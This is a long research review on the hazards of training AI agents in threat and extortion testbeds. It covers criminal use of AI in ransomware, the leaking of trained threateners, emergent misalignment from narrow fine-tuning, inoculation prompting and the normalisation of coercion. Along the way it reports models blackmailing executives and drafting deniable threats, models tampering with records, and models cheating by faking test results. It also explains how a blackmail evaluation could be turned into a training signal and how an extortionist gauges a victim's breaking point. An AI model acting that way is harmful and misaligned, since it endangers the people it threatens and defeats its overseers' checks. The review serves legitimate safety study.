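Blackmail rates of this kind measure how often a model acts against the organisation it works for. An extortionist needs a model that will threaten other people on request, and one of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues comes closer to that. A user asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to help win a colleague's vote on an executive's pay. When she asked for confidential material about the colleague, the model found a personnel note about his undisclosed relationship with a former subordinate. It then drafted a message that he would understand as a threat but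 anyone else would read as an ordinary remark about teamwork, and described it as "entirely deniable". This is the covert kind of threat that Schiller describes, and the model needed no special training to write it.

Models differ in how much wrongdoing they will assist, so an extortionist refused by one model can try another. In a fraud simulation run 20 times per model, DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

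### What extortionists already do with AI

Criminals also use AI, and much of the reported use comes before any bargaining. Markovic (2026), in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*, reports that the group behind the Aur0ra ransomware gave AI agents stolen credentials and let them move through victims' networks. Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, describes an attack carried out partly by a person and partly by an AI agent. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* gives a high figure, but the link could be anything from using AI to write a phishing email to using it to calculate a ransom.

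Sources disagree about how far these attacks run without people. The security firm Sysdig presented the JadePuffer case as the first ransomware attack that an AI agent planned and executed from start to finish (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*). *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that a person still directed the choice of targets, built the infrastructure and oversaw every stage.

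The ransomware group TITAN describes an AI that comes closer to being skilled at extortion. The Russian newspaper article *ИИ-вымогатели* (Самусенко, 2026) relays an account of the group from researchers at the security firm Positive Technologies. TITAN says that its AI sorts stolen documents, finds the files that would most damage the victim's reputation, looks for signs of tax evasion and calculates the largest ransom the victim can certainly pay. The gang may be exaggerating, but leaked messages show that members of another group, The Gentlemen, discussed using their own AI to find the files that would put the most pressure on victims. *Ransomware & IA* (Marchive, 2026) likewise reports that extortionists now use AI to exploit the value of stolen data as well as to run attacks.

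RUSI argues that new business methods have driven ransomware more than new technology has. Gangs switched from targeting individuals to targeting organisations that could pay more, tailored their opening demands to each victim and built brands that victims would trust in negotiations. Most criminals keep using what works until it stops being profitable. On this view, perhaps few existing gangs would adopt a well-trained threatener, even if it were freely available.

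However, one of RUSI's own examples suggests that a trained threatener could be useful to extortion gangs. The Cl0p group exploited a flaw in the file-transfer product MOVEit to obtain data on more than a thousand victims at once, and there were signs that it struggled to manage so many. If bargaining with each victim takes up a gang's time, an agent that could bargain competently would let the gang extort more victims at once.

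### Demands, breaking points and commitment

These cases weaken the argument from misuse because they show that extortionists can already get AI to write threats. But a successful extortionist also has to choose a demand, judge how much pressure the target can withstand, and convince the target that refusal will lead to harm.

The blackmail experiments test little of this. The model didn't have to decide how much to demand, since only one concession would save it. The published rates also don't show what a model would do after Johnson refused. Johnson might reasonably have doubted the threat, because a system wiped at 5 p.m. can't send anything afterwards unless it has arranged to in advance. Some models also gave up their leverage at once by revealing the affair, since Johnson could then no longer keep it secret by making a concession. In one run Claude Sonnet 3.6 emailed Johnson's wife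 about it, and in another Gemini 2.5 Flash told the whole company.

A simple calculation shows how much skill could add. Suppose the threatener loses 2 by carrying out a threat, as in Clifton's game, but targets would lose different amounts, with all losses between 0 and 10 equally likely. Each target knows its own loss and gives in if the demand is smaller. A threatener that can't tell the targets apart does best by demanding 4 from everyone. Six in ten pay, and the threatener carries out the threat against the other four, so it averages 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.6 per target.

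A threatener that could read each target's loss exactly would demand slightly less than that loss. It would collect about 5 on average and never have to carry out a threat. The better threatener would therefore take about three times as much while doing less visible damage, so the number of threats carried out would be a poor measure of how dangerous it was.

The threatener's gain also depends on how reliably it carries out its threats. Suppose it can't tell targets apart and carries out only half of its refused threats, and the targets know this. Each target then gives in only to demands below half of its loss. The best single demand falls from 4 to 2, and the threatener's average gain falls from 1.6 to 0.8. In this example, full commitment doubles the gain, and adding perfect knowledge of the targets triples it again.

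What a testbed would add depends on its design. If the demand is fixed at 5, as in Clifton's game, the agent gets no practice in choosing demands. An agent that sets its own demands and learns which ones succeed gets feedback that a general model asked to write a ransom note does not. TITAN's tool, if it works as the gang says, already uses a victim's documents to estimate how much the victim can pay, but that may be well above what the victim will pay.

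Training would probably add most to a threatener's ability to judge a target's breaking point. Learning this takes many negotiations in which the threatener makes a demand, the target resists, and the threatener finds out whether it pushed too hard. A testbed could easily supply thousands of these, with a recorded outcome for each. A language-model agent trained on them might learn to tell which excuses are genuine and when a target is about to pay. A small network could learn this only about targets in its own game.

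Training an AI to carry out threats would add much less to what criminals already have. Once a gang has stolen a company's files, it can easily publish them, and its brand already gives victims some reason to believe it will. Commitment is harder when carrying out the threat would also do serious harm to the threatener, as it would for a state threatening war. Hammond and colleagues cite the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders were incapacitated.

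An agent trained to execute threats could in principle serve a similar purpose, but a short script could too. In either case, the target has to believe that nobody will switch the system off, and training the agent gives the target no evidence of that. Clifton's warning therefore applies more directly to research on how agents can prove their commitments to one another than to a network that has learned to choose "execute".

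### What could leave the laboratory

Small networks can leak easily, but this matters little because anyone can use Press and Dyson's paper to calculate the four probabilities that define an extortioner's strategy in the prisoner's dilemma.

For a language-model agent, the weights are the most dangerous part because they contain the skill, ready to use. A laboratory can keep them private, but it can't recall them once someone has copied them. The training data are nearly as useful to an outsider, who could train another model to imitate transcripts of successful extortion without repeating the trial and error that produced them. An outsider with the code could repeat the training, but would also need a capable model and the computing power to train it.

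The training method is the hardest part to keep from spreading, because a paper can hardly report the result without describing it. Most of the method is to reward the agent for what it extracts from its targets and to vary those targets. Even if a paper left out the details, readers would learn that the approach works, which may be the most useful thing for an imitator to know.

Researchers also have good reasons to publish. Anthropic released the code for its blackmail experiments so that others could replicate and extend them, and Lynch and colleagues made their transcripts public. Neither release includes a trained threatener, but a test for blackmail can be turned into training for it. Anthropic used a language model and text matching to decide which responses counted as blackmail, and someone else could use those decisions to reward a model for blackmailing. Kutasov and colleagues generated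 tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the test to train Claude to behave well in them. Training that favoured the opposite answers would push a model to behave badly.

Keeping a trained agent private therefore wouldn't contain all of the risk. Some of the risk already exists, because the materials for training a crude blackmailer are public. The most significant addition a new testbed could release would be realistic targets that respond, since an agent needs them to learn how to bargain.

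### Expected harm and defensive benefit

The expected harm from a testbed is the chance that something useful leaks, multiplied by the chance that someone uses it and by the damage they do beyond what they would have done anyway. For small networks, that additional damage is close to zero, so even a modest scientific benefit justifies the work. For a language-model agent skilled at bargaining, none of the three factors is negligible, and nobody has good estimates of them.

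*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* gives a reason to expect limited damage. If everyone becomes better at coercion, the gains tend to cancel out, just as two chess players who both train may keep the same relative skill. Gains in cooperation don't cancel, because each side benefits when the other improves. The argument is strongest for coercion that only transfers wealth, but deterrence may also restrain destructive coercion. Nuclear-armed states, for example, have moderated their aggression towards one another.

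This reasoning fits rival companies or states better than it fits criminals and their victims. A school can't deter a ransomware gang by becoming a better extortionist. It needs other skills, such as recognising a bluff or holding out while it restores its data, and these don't automatically improve with progress in making threats. Extortionists could also profit while their targets catch up.

Developers could use a trained threatener as a testbed to find out which arguments or forms of pressure make their own models concede, then train the models to resist. This would benefit every user of those models, whereas harm would occur only if someone obtained the threatener and misused it. However, such training would not protect a person who receives a threat directly.

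The researchers who raised the dual-use worry have not concluded that all such work should stop. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* asks whether researchers can build test environments for the coercive disposition of AI agents. Hammond and colleagues recommend preliminary studies that demonstrate the risks and benefits of agents that can make commitments. Both proposals allow experiments that measure existing models without training them to be better at making threats.

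The case for training therefore depends on what it would reveal that measurement alone wouldn't. Researchers can use a script to test whether a target holds out against a fixed demand. But to measure how quickly a threatener can learn a target's breaking point, they may have to train an agent to find it, and that agent would have the skill an extortionist would most want.

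## Whether training on threats changes how a model behaves elsewhere

A model trained in a threat testbed could do harm even if no extortionist ever got hold of it. Rewarding the model for coercion in a game might teach it a broader trait that also appears when people use it for ordinary work. For example, a company might ask the model to negotiate with a supplier and find that it had tried to frighten the supplier into a discount.

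This concern hardly applies to small policy networks, which do nothing outside their game. A language model uses the same weights for every task, and its training data includes a great deal about extortionists, who in most stories are also cruel and dishonest. Training that makes the model more likely to write an extortionist's threats might therefore also make it more likely to write cruel or dishonest text in other tasks.

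The trait can do harm only if it spreads beyond the laboratory. A research group that trains a copy of an open model, measures it and deletes it exposes nobody. The danger is greater if a company includes threat games in a product's training, or if the group releases its threat-trained model and others build on it. Published transcripts could also spread the trait, though more slowly, if developers use them to train later models. This risk is therefore a much stronger reason to avoid training commercial models on threats than to avoid an isolated experiment.

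### Selfish play in the prisoner's dilemma

The closest evidence from a game is in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs* (Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, 2025). The researchers used reinforcement learning to maximise a language model's payoff in the iterated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and the model learned to defect. They then gave it three tests of social preferences. In the Dictator Game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Social Value Orientation measures how someone weighs their own gain against another person's. The Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry Questionnaire covers self-regard and hostility towards rivals. On these tests, the model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than it had been before training.

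Because the opponent was cooperative, the training rewarded the model for taking from someone who put up little resistance. This is exploitation, but the model doesn't make a demand or accept a loss to harm an opponent who refuses.

The three tests were also fairly similar to the game, since all of them concern how to weigh one's own interests against someone else's. They don't show whether the model would deceive its user or give dangerous advice. A questionnaire is also limited because a model's description of itself may not match what it does as an agent.

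Training on the same game can also make a model less selfish. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024) describes fine-tuning models on the iterated prisoner's dilemma with rewards that encode moral principles. Some rewards depended on the action itself and others on its consequences for both players. Some of the resulting strategies carried over to other simple games, and a model that had learned to play selfishly could unlearn that strategy. Selfishness learned in a game may therefore be reversible, though this evidence comes only from games.

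### Models trained to bargain

Bargaining is closer to extortion because the parties negotiate over a payment in ordinary language. In *Used Car Salesbots*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models haggle over groceries. Suppose the buyer can get a kilogram of rice elsewhere for $2 and the seller can sell it elsewhere for $1. Any price in between benefits both, so they have $1 to divide. In each round, both send a message and a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. If they never agree, both get nothing.

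Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to maximise its share of that gap, but did not reward it for lying. GPT-5.2 then rated its honesty from 0 for an outright lie to 4 for helping the other side against its own interest. The table shows the changes from the untrained model when the trained party knew both sides' limits and the other party knew only its own. GRPO and CISPO are reinforcement learning methods.

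| Trained role | Method | Change in price, as a share of the gap | Change in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

In the rice example, a change of 0.35 is 35 cents. The seller trained with CISPO pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so on average buyers would have done better to buy elsewhere. Its deal rate was also 28 percentage points lower. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a single model by having it negotiate against itself in both roles, it became a more aggressive seller. When only one side knew both limits, the two sides' combined gains fell by up to 14 per cent of the gap between those limits.

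The trained models' messages stayed bland, so anyone monitoring such a model for hostile language would miss the change. In one example, a seller proposed to discuss a mutually agreeable deal while asking $7.00 for salt that the buyer could get elsewhere for $6.17.

The dishonesty was partly present without this training, as five untrained models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored only about 1.0 to 1.3 for honesty when they knew more than the other side. Training made Qwen3-8B less honest, even outside the condition it was trained in. Sellers trained to exploit an uninformed buyer lost even more honesty, 0.74 to 0.85 points, when neither side knew the other's limit. But training did not make the model consistently more ruthless. The trained sellers became less trusting in that condition, while the trained buyers became slightly more trusting.

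Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured honesty only inside the bargaining game, so they don't show that the model would lie about anything else. They trained one base model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the agents had no memory of earlier negotiations. The training also didn't involve threats, since a seller who walks away leaves the buyer no worse off. The experiment does show that a model can learn to deceive without being explicitly rewarded for deception.

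### The plan to train models on spite

A more direct test of harmful play was under way in 2024. Taylor (2024), in *Measurement Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes three fine-tuning experiments by Maxime Riché:

- Train a model to act rationally and selfishly where this means refusing to cooperate, as in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, then test it where self-interest may favour cooperation.
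- Train a model to behave spitefully in simple scenarios based on the prisoner's dilemma, then test for spite in other settings.
- Train a model to assist a spiteful user, then test whether it's spiteful when no such user is giving instructions.

The first design would show whether a model had learned to pursue its own interests or simply to defect. In the first case, it should cooperate once cooperation serves those interests; in the second, it would keep defecting. The third design matters for threat testbeds because researchers might train a model to make threats on someone else's behalf and hope that it treats this as following instructions. All three experiments also tested whether the training changed the model's answers to questions about its personality.

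Published results from these experiments are hard to find. In early 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* still treated the choice of empirical research direction as open. That December, its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* mentioned unpublished work on training conditions that may induce spite, including reinforcement learning on constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. As of December 2026, the Center's *Research* page marks Taylor's agenda as superseded and doesn't appear to list any results on training for spite. The lack of published results doesn't mean that the experiments found nothing. Taylor left the organisation in August 2025, and its empirical work moved towards the study of "personas", the characters that a model can adopt. The Center's *Model Persona Research Agenda* still gives particular weight to spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness.

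*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) presents the theoretical case for expecting spite. It defines a spiteful agent as one that, at least under some conditions, intrinsically values frustrating other agents' preferences. Training could favour spite as a commitment device, because others give in more readily to an agent that seems willing to accept losses in a conflict. It could also favour spite when harming others directly earns reward, such as when only the highest scorer survives. A model might also copy spite from human examples, or acquire it through some other failure of generalisation.

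In Clifton's threat game, a little spite is enough to make a threat credible. Carrying out the threat lowers the threatener's payoff by 2 and the target's by 10. If the threatener values each unit of the target's loss at *s* units of its own payoff, carrying out the threat is worth 10*s* − 2 to it. In a single round, it will therefore carry out the threat rather than back down whenever *s* exceeds 0.2.

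A designer who rewards an agent for carrying out threats doesn't need it to be spiteful. But the agent gets the same reward whether it is following the rules of the exercise, wants the reward, or wants the target to suffer. The designer can't tell from the agent's behaviour inside the game which of these motives the training has produced.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. Some claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice or acted deceptively. Broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

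The training set contained 6,000 examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) says the original experiments found misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent on a wider set of 48 questions fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues report rates as high as 50 per cent in some cases. The models also sometimes gave good answers to the same kinds of question.

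In a control experiment, the researchers changed the user's request to ask for insecure code for a computer security class. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, although the code was nearly the same. This suggests that the model responded to the apparent intention behind the code. Unlike a teacher who supplies flawed code on request, a coder who secretly plants flaws in a customer's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways.

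Later experiments produced similar effects with much milder training data that didn't show anyone being harmed. In one listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk, *School of Reward Hacks*, researchers trained models on more than a thousand examples of cheating at harmless tasks, such as writing poetry to satisfy a flawed scoring rule. After this training, GPT-4.1 fantasised about setting up a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time after being trained to express unpopular tastes in music and architecture.

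It's unclear whether threats in a game would resemble the secret flaws or the classroom exercise. The threatener announces the harm openly, the rules permit it, and the target may be another program, all of which favour the classroom comparison. But a realistic testbed would present the target as a person or company with something to lose, and the more convincing the testbed was, the less the model's behaviour would look like an exercise.

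### Disagreement about what spreads

Nadaf's experiments support the idea that harmful training brings out a character the model could already represent. Before doing any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf found a small set of directions in the internal activity of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, called a persona subspace, that represented who was speaking. Nadaf found them by having the model read identical answers with the speaker described as either reckless or cautious, then comparing its internal activity in the two cases.

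Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the directions from its internal activity at every step. The rate of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the directions to a model without the harmful training raised its rate from zero to as much as 45.4 per cent.

This method has a serious drawback as a safeguard for a threat testbed, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice that Nadaf was training it to give. A model trained to make threats in the same way might be safe only because it never made any. Removing the directions after training removed only about a third of the misalignment. The experiment also did not reproduce the contrast between secret and educational insecure code in the model's answers. Models trained on the educational version gave misaligned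 answers 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for those trained on the secret version. The expected difference did appear in the direction of the first training step, but it was small.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that the spread of bad behaviour to a new prompt depends mainly on how close that prompt is to the training data in the model's internal representation. For 822 prompts, they measured that distance before fine-tuning and compared it with how "evil" the answers were afterwards. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation was −0.73, so the model behaved worse on prompts closer to its training data. They averaged the scores within groups of prompts, which makes the pattern look less noisy than it would for single prompts.

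The format of the training data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code or code as advice without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average. They also found that datasets in different formats produced different internal directions of misalignment. Removing the direction learned from insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice worse. Prompting a model to play an evil character didn't produce the same pattern of distance, which they take as evidence against the persona explanation.

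The two explanations imply different effects from training a model to make threats. If the training brings out a generally villainous character, the model might become dangerous on almost any subject. If the effect depends mostly on how closely a situation resembles the training, the model would change most in negotiations, disputes and other situations where someone can refuse a demand. That change would be narrower, but a tendency to coerce would do the most harm in those situations. Training in a testbed where the model picks moves by number might affect its conversations less than training in one where it writes threatening letters.

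Measuring the change with a single score could be misleading. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. Models with similar overall rates of bad behaviour often misbehaved in quite different ways. For most datasets they also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no broad misalignment. They trained each model on each dataset only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Coercion isn't one of the eight behaviours, so this test could miss a large increase in how often a model threatens people.

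### Learning by reward rather than imitation

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate examples. A threat testbed would more often use reinforcement learning, and the evidence from reinforcement learning is less alarming. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov rewarded two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, for passing programming tasks, which they could do by cheating. The models learned to cheat, for example by replacing the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning beforehand.

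The cheating spread to some new tasks, mostly ones that resembled the training. But Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially no broader misalignment, either in the models' answers to questions or in simulated tasks where they could sabotage work or cooperate with malicious people. When they trained the same two models by imitation instead, both became broadly misaligned, so unusual resistance to misalignment doesn't fully explain the first result.

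Earlier experiments with reinforcement learning gave different results. Yudelson and Ivanov recount that Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks from its production training and found strong misalignment, including sabotage. The UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models and got inconsistent results. Both groups had first trained their models on documents describing the possible cheats, while Yudelson and Ivanov let their models discover them. They suggest that such documents may lead a model to think of cheating as a single trait and to associate it with malice. If so, training on threats could be particularly risky, because language models already have a rich concept of blackmail and blackmailers.

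Reinforcement learning may also have fewer side effects because it changes the model less. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) found that it preserves a model's earlier knowledge and abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does, even when both reach similar performance on the new task. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's behaviour on the new task had shifted, measured by KL divergence, which indicates how much two probability distributions differ.

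This measure suggests that a reluctant model, such as a well-behaved commercial one, is a riskier starting point than a model that already plays villains readily, because training would have to change it further. Suppose training raises the probability of carrying out a refused threat to 99 per cent. If the model started at 50 per cent, the KL divergence is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5), or about 0.64. If it started at 1 per cent, the divergence is about 4.5, seven times as much. Applying Shenfeld and colleagues' result to threats is speculative, because they studied the loss of knowledge and abilities rather than changes in character.

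Jiao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, but they did find a change outside the game. The two results are compatible because their tests were close to the game, while many of Yudelson and Ivanov's were far from programming. Together with the findings on distance, these results suggest that a model rewarded for threats would be more likely to coerce people in other conflicts than to start praising dictators.

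### Inoculation prompting

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have developed a low-effort way to limit the spread of trained behaviour to other situations, called inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction afterwards. In one demonstration, they trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capitals, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained model still wrote in capitals but answered in English.

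The instruction probably works by making the behaviour unsurprising. If a model has been told to speak Spanish, training it on Spanish answers creates little pressure to change its general behaviour. The security class may have worked the same way. In the Center's experiments, the method reduced emergent misalignment from several kinds of fine-tuning and protected against hidden triggers planted in the training data. Anthropic found that it prevented the misalignment that came from cheating in reinforcement learning. Nadaf found that an inoculating instruction reduced the push towards misalignment in the first training step, and that a scrambled instruction of the same length had only about a tenth of the effect. Nadaf did not check the fully trained model.

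In a threat testbed, developers might tell the model that it's playing an extortionist in an exercise and should carry out its threats. They would hope that it does so only when told to.

With this method, however, prompts that resemble the instruction may still bring out the unwanted behaviour. A company might trigger it by telling its negotiating agent to be tough and never bluff. A variant called stratified inoculation prompting addresses this by mixing in examples confidently known to be safe, under varied prompts that don't ask for the behaviour. According to the Center's summary, this reduced leakage of the behaviour to the level of a model trained on clean data. The safe examples were 5 per cent of the data, but the researchers repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training.

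Another side effect is that wanted behaviour can become tied to the instruction and weaken without it. Rewording the instruction during training helps restore the wanted behaviour but also lets more of the unwanted behaviour through. This side effect should matter less in a threat testbed, where the researcher would be happy for everything the model learned to stay inside the exercise. The more serious limitation is that the model has to respond to the instruction. If it refuses to play an extortionist when asked, the threats it later learns to make will still be surprising given the instruction.

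A newer method, inoculation adapters, avoids this by using a removable set of extra weights in place of the instruction. Researchers train these weights to produce the bad behaviour, attach them while the model learns its task, and then discard them. In tests on nine setups and five families of models, the method generally offered a better balance between keeping wanted traits and suppressing unwanted ones, though the size of the improvement was uncertain. It also introduced fewer surprising back doors than inoculation prompting. In a threat testbed, however, the discarded weights might contain much of the skill that the researchers wanted to study.

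### Punitiveness and deterrence

Researchers who look for harmful changes after training have to decide what counts as harmful. Taylor lists punitiveness, a tendency to impose or recommend large punishments on wrongdoers, among the traits that could make catastrophic conflict more likely. But an agent that never punishes anyone is easy to exploit, and Taylor says researchers must distinguish punitiveness from desirable behaviour such as enforcing norms and deterring attacks.

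Macé and colleagues draw a related distinction between vengeful agents, which value harming those they believe have wronged them, and deterrent agents, which punish to influence future behaviour. The two act alike in most games. Macé and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that people often take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence. A model trained on human writing could pick up the same habit.

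Training may fail to keep punishments in proportion because successful threats are never carried out. In Clifton's game, the target loses 5 by giving in, so any harm above 5 is enough to make it give in if the harm is certain to follow a refusal. Suppose the threatener loses a fifth as much as the target when it carries out a threat, as in that game, and the target refuses by mistake once in 10,000 rounds. Raising the threatened harm from 10 to 1,000 would then lose the threatener about 0.02 more per round on average, compared with the payment of 5. That difference would barely affect training, so an agent could leave the testbed with a policy of inflicting a hundred times as much harm as in the original game. Macé and colleagues make the same point about punishments that keep agents cooperating but never have to be used.

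An experimenter can separate the motives by giving the agent a chance to harm someone when doing so can't affect anyone's future behaviour. The last round of a game works if no other player will learn what happened. But an agent trained to keep its word would also carry out an earlier threat there. The experimenter should therefore offer a harm that the agent never threatened, make the agent give up some reward to inflict it, and see whether the agent inflicts it more often on targets that refused its demands. Varying the amount of harm available would also show whether the agent does more harm than deterrence requires.

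Reducing punitiveness could have drawbacks. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that an agent known to be less spiteful may receive worse offers, though they expect this effect to be fairly small. Taylor asks whether training a model to resist exploitation makes it more punitive. If it does, researchers who train targets to hold out against extortion could produce some of the punitiveness they were trying to prevent.

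### An experiment on threats themselves

None of the experiments on selfish play, bargaining, insecure code or cheating rewarded a model for making threats or carrying them out, so the claim that threat training would change behaviour elsewhere is an inference from related behaviour. The inference is plausible for similar situations, such as other negotiations, but weaker for unrelated subjects.

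A direct test could start with several copies of one open model and train them to negotiate in ordinary language, with the same characters and sums of money. Only the rewarded behaviour or the instructions would differ:

| Copy | Rewarded behaviour | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener | Makes demands backed by harm and carries them out after refusals | Measures the effect in dispute |
| Bargainer | Reaches profitable deals, with no harmful move available | Shows what training on negotiation does by itself |
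| Enforcer | Harms partners who break an agreement that both accepted | Separates extortion from punishment |
| Instructed threatener | Same as the threatener, but the prompt asks for extortion | Tests inoculation prompting |

The researchers could train a fifth copy to imitate the threatener's transcripts, which would show whether the behavior spreads further when a model learns it from examples than from reward. They could also train one copy only to make threats and another only to carry out threats made by a script, since either habit might spread without the other.

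They would then test every copy in situations increasingly unlike the game, perhaps starting with another threat game, then a salary negotiation, a customer complaint and finally questions about health or history. They should count covert threats as well as open ones, and record whether the model has simply become less competent. They should also check whether the model recognises that it's being tested, since recognising a test seems to have lowered blackmail rates in some Claude models.

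The researchers would need a lot of data to detect small effects. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a coercion rate of 3 per cent from one of 1 per cent, at the 5 per cent significance level, they would need about 770 independent responses from each copy of the model. Answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so most of the responses would have to come from different prompts. The researchers should also repeat the training with different random seeds and on more than one family of models.

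If the threatener coerced people in salary negotiations more often than the bargainer did, that would directly support the argument against training deployed models on threats. Developers would have less reason to worry about ordinary use if the threatener differed from the bargainer only in other threat games. If the enforcer changed as much as the threatener, the hazard would come from rewarding harm of any kind, so training agents to uphold agreements by punishment would also be hazardous.

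## Whether building such agents makes coercion more acceptable

Threat research could also do harm by making coercion seem normal, even if nobody stole an agent and no company trained a product on threats. This worry combines three separate claims:

- Researchers and developers who work with threatening agents may come to see threats as an ordinary bargaining tool.
- Published transcripts of threatening agents may end up in training data and teach later models that AI systems make threats.
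- Agents may copy threats from other agents they work with.

The claim about researchers rests mainly on an analogy with Cold War strategy. The other two claims have some experimental support: stories about AI characters can change how often a model blackmails people, and agents readily copy cheating from one another. But neither set of experiments tested whether seeing threats leads to more threats.

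### Researchers and the language of strategy

In 1984 Carol Cohn joined a seminar on nuclear strategy and was shocked by how calmly the men there discussed mass death. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) argues that a specialised language helps strategists to think and act as they do. *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited* (Larkin, 2025) recounts how Cohn learned the language, enjoyed speaking it, and then noticed that she had begun to think of nuclear war as remote from human lives. Larkin, who also studies nuclear strategy, admits to growing frustrated with outsiders who recoil from the jargon.

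Something similar could happen to people who build threat testbeds, where "execute" is the name of an action and the target's ruin is a payoff of −10. Someone who spends months raising a threatener's success rate may stop noticing that success means extortion. However, Cohn and Larkin describe changes in how people think and feel, and these changes may not affect what they do. Larkin leaves open whether sanitised language makes leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons.

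Some theorists avoid euphemisms. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, analyses a game much like Clifton's. Ellsberg uses "coercion" for both blackmail and deterrence, which could make blackmail sound respectable or deterrence sound sinister. He later leaked the Pentagon Papers, the US government's secret history of the Vietnam War, so studying coercion evidently didn't make him accept it.

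The Vietnam War is the main evidence that strategic theory encouraged coercion. Schelling had described limited war as a form of bargaining that uses force to send signals to the enemy. According to Sent (2006), in *Some Like it Cold*, an adviser to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked Schelling what kind of bombing would send North Vietnam the right signals. Schelling struggled to answer, but thought the campaign should last no more than a few weeks. It lasted from March 1965 until the end of October 1968. Sent also quotes the historian Philip Mirowski, who says that Schelling made the idea of limited war "palatable", which is close to saying that the theory made coercion acceptable.

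The journalist Fred Kaplan blames Schelling more directly. In History News Network's extract *Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling's little-known role in the Vietnam War*, he writes that President Johnson and McNamara "adopted Schelling's concept" when they wanted to step up military action. But Clifton cites Kaplan for a different point, that naive use of idealised models may do more harm than good. A model can mislead people about whether a threat will work without making them more comfortable with threats, so the worry about acceptability is an inference from Clifton's warning.

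Other writers give the theory a smaller role. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Schelling* (2005) argues that one of Schelling's critics exaggerates Schelling's part in the war, but agrees that he was wrong to expect bombing to send a clear message. Bombs affect many groups within a country and can strengthen its hard-liners. Origins' *Blind Oracles*, a review of Bruce Kuklick's history of foreign-policy intellectuals, reports that many of their theories merely justified policies. In the 1950s, for example, the Air Force generally ignored the strategists it funded at the RAND Corporation unless their advice supported a larger budget.

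Kuklick argues that experts misread the Cuban Missile Crisis as a victory for gradual escalation and then tried the same approach in Vietnam. If he is right, they were copying an apparent success as well as applying a theory. *Coercive Diplomacy* (2002) adds that the crises over Berlin and Cuba had prompted some of the theorists' writing.

Studying deterrence also helped restrain threats. According to openDemocracy, thinking like Schelling's helped move the United States away from "massive retaliation", the policy of answering any Soviet transgression with overwhelming force. The replacement was a nuclear force that could survive a surprise attack and strike back, which gave the other side less reason to strike first. The psychologist Charles Osgood used similar tools to design a disarmament strategy of gradual, reciprocated steps. Weintraub (2016), in *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality*,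 writes that Osgood meant it as the opposite of the strategist Herman Kahn's theory of escalation. Sent reports that when Schelling ran war games for senior officials in 1961, he couldn't get a war started however provocative he made the scenario.

The study of deterrence may therefore have made nuclear war less likely while making limited bombing look more manageable, but historians have no way to test this.

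Experiments with students do allow comparisons, though they measure selfishness rather than coercion. Ifcher and Zarghamee found that brief exposure to the assumptions of standard economics made people behave more selfishly in a laboratory (*The rapid evolution of homo economicus*). But King's College London's *Does studying economics make you more self-centred?* (2024) reports an experiment in which studying economics mostly did not make students more self-centred. Perhaps a lesson in self-interest affects people's next decision more than their character.

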